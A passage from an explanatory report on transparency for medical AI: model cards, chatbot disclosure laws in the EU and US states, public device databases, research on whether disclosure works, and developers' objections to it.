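| Regulatory approval | None yet; FDA application in preparation |
| Intended use | Advises adults how urgently to seek care for new symptoms |
| Intended users | Adults in the United States who write in English |
| Out-of-scope uses | Children, pregnancy, medicine doses, suicidal crises |
| Known risks and limitations | May give less urgent advice when users play down their symptoms |
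| Known biases | No misses in 60 emergencies described in limited English, which rules out only miss rates above about 5% |
| Clinical risk level | High |
| Output | One of four levels of urgency, with reasons |
| Foundation model | Rented language model, fixed version; the supplier does not disclose its training data |
| Input data | What the user types; no medical records |
| Testing | No misses in 300 simulated emergencies; 48 of 400 mild cases sent to hospital unnecessarily |
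| Validation | Outside researchers tested it with 300 volunteers; 71% chose the right action, against 58% using a search engine |
| Disclosure to patients | Notice at the start of every chat that the app is an AI |

The entries that show the app's weaknesses would be the most useful to a clinic. A clinic with many patients who speak little English would know to ask for more tests before recommending the app. It would also see that the app sends 12% of people with mild symptoms to hospital unnecessarily.

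However, developers fill in these cards themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* describes Aidoc's card for software that looks for bleeding in the brain on scans. Aidoc rates the tool's clinical risk as low and says doctors should use it alongside other information and their own judgement. A reader could reasonably disagree with that rating. CHAI runs a public registry of completed cards, so outsiders can at least see what a company has claimed.

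### Users

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Companies must make this clear by the start of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty applies to AI wellness coaches and general chatbots as well as to medical devices. National authorities enforce it and can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

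In the United States, the duty depends on the state and on the kind of chatbot.

| Law | What it covers | What users must be told | Duty in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise; known minors also get a reminder every three hours | A protocol that includes referral to a crisis service |
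| New York's companion law, since November 2025 | AI companions | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user |
| Utah HB 452, since May 2025 | Mental health chatbots | That it is an AI, before first use, after a week's absence and whenever they ask | None specified |
| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | Clinical messages that a healthcare provider's generative AI writes | That an AI wrote the message, and how to reach a person; exempt if a licensed professional reviewed it | None specified |

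SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. This probably includes many therapy chatbots but leaves out a symptom checker that only asks about symptoms. It is less clear whether the law covers a general chatbot, since some people use one for companionship and others for tasks such as editing spreadsheets.

California requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as "I don't want to wake up tomorrow." The operator must refer these users to a service such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and must publish the protocol on its website. A user who is harmed because the operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

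From July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These counts will be hard to interpret because a company with 10,000 referrals may have more users than one with 1,000, or a detector that raises more false alarms. The counts also don't show how many suicidal users the chatbot missed. The state could learn more by requiring every operator to run the same set of test messages and publish the share its chatbot caught.

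These laws also face pressure from the president's executive order on state AI rules. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* (Ghavi, Glucksman and Katsuki, 2025) explains that the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding conditions. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself.

### The public

When the FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route, it normally posts a summary that the manufacturer wrote. The manufacturer may instead promise to send safety information to anyone who asks. For De Novo devices, the FDA writes a summary of its decision, which tends to be more detailed. Reports of injuries and malfunctions go into another public database, but the FDA doesn't verify each one, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm.

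The FDA's list of AI devices gives each product's name, maker, authorisation date and medical field, with a link to its record. The list is incomplete and covers only authorised devices. A user who can't find a symptom checker there won't know whether the app is unlawful, exempt from review or recorded under a different name.

Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers have had to register new devices in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. The deadline for many devices already on sale was 28 November. Notified bodies must also record their certificates there. The part of the database for reporting serious incidents did not become compulsory in May. Only makers of implants and Class III devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. A member of the public can therefore check that a Class IIa symptom checker has a certificate, but has no right to see how many emergencies it missed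 in testing.

The MHRA's public register mainly lists manufacturers and the types of device they have registered. The UK's National Commission has proposed making safety information searchable. Its chairs write in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that trust "must be earned". The searchable record would help most if it covered self-declared Class I apps and listed known faults by version. The government accepted the proposal in October but has not yet made it law.

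App stores reach far more people than these databases. Apple and Google show what data an app collects, based on the developer's own answers. Google requires health apps that aren't authorised as medical devices to state in their store descriptions that they are not medical devices. In 2026, Apple began asking makers of health apps whether their product is a regulated device and displaying the answer. These labels are easy to find, but a developer who wrongly believes that a symptom checker isn't a device will pass that mistake on to users.

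Some information about how AI performs becomes public only after a lawsuit. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. Reviewers reversed 58% of the AI's non-approvals, a figure that a model card written before the pilot could not have contained.

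### Does disclosure work?

FDA summaries of AI devices leave out a lot. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the results. The average was 3.3 out of 17, and more than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) found that 95.5% of 691 summaries gave no demographic information about the patients in the tests.

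The FDA sees the full application, so a thin summary doesn't mean the company did little testing. But a clinic choosing between two devices can't compare evidence it can't see. Disclosure doesn't seem much better for European products. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documents of 14 certified radiology products and found that they contained a median of 29% of the information the researchers looked for.

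Privacy labels can be wrong. In 2023 the nonprofit Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them.

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to the questions that included a warning such as "I am not a doctor" fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%. The study counted warnings in the replies, so it would have missed a permanent notice beside the chat window. It also did not test whether users came to harm without the warnings.

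Experiments suggest that labels affect people, though not always in a useful way. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. The text was identical, but people rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, and they were less willing to follow it. A label that makes people doubt all advice equally could do harm if the advice is to call an ambulance. The study measured what people said they would do, and people with real symptoms may act differently.

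*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging people from trusting a language model too much. Its 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. The measures reduced reliance on wrong answers, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to trust the model. The questions were not about health, but the result fits the finding by Bean's team at Oxford that users struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. A general warning does not help users do that, but a specific one such as "this app has not been tested on children" might, because a parent can act on it.

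The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that frequent reminders could also distress isolated users, and that people who confide in chatbots often already know they are talking to software. This effect has not yet been measured, but states that require reminders every three hours could test for it by comparing different wordings.

### Developers' objections

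Developers object that disclosure exposes trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern for code and the exact instructions they give a model. A detailed list of prompts that defeat an app's safeguards could also help attackers. But most of the 31 attributes are descriptions and results, from which a competitor would learn little. A company can publish how often its app misses emergencies and give the prompts that cause the misses only to the regulator. Secrecy also harms buyers. When the California Department of Justice asked hospitals about their algorithms in an inquiry that began in 2022, many said that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls" and that they relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was unbiased.

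Cost is another objection. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and counts savings indefinitely into the future, so it isn't the cost of model cards alone. Some of the work will also move to hospitals. Suppose a developer spends 200 hours on a card that 300 hospitals use. If each hospital instead had to spend ten hours finding the same answers, the total would be 3,000 hours. Hospitals must still by law make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and the cards gave them an easy place to look.

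Developers of certified record systems also complained that rivals outside the programme had no such duty. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system companies, welcomed the final rule in general terms. The complaint is fair, but extending the duty to rivals would have resolved it as well as abolishing the duty.

ONC seems to have been swayed most by the objection that nobody reads the cards. When it proposed removing them, the agency wrote that it had found no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" using a source attribute. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay by a company founder, replies that the cards were mainly for hospital buyers and quality committees. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some made the same point, according to Nonalgorithmic.

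That reply is plausible but incomplete. ONC's statement included administrators, and the critics give no figures on how often committees opened the cards. ONC's evidence is weak too. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed dropping it, and vendors and hospitals would normally hold any records of who opened the cards. The rule also required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so many bedside doctors may never have been able to open a card.

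In CHAI's March 2025 survey, about 90% of roughly 150 respondents called AI transparency important. But the respondents came from a group that promotes transparency, and their support for it doesn't show that they read model cards. A better survey would have asked a sample of hospitals whether a model card had ever led them to reject a tool, restrict it or ask for more evidence.

The Regulatory Review's essay proposes making the cards readable by software and numbering each version, so that a hospital's systems could check them continuously. The hospital could then get an automatic alert when a supplier changed the model behind a tool, a change that a committee's yearly review would miss. The figures would still come from the developer, so buyers would need an outside tester to confirm the most important ones, such as the share of emergencies missed.
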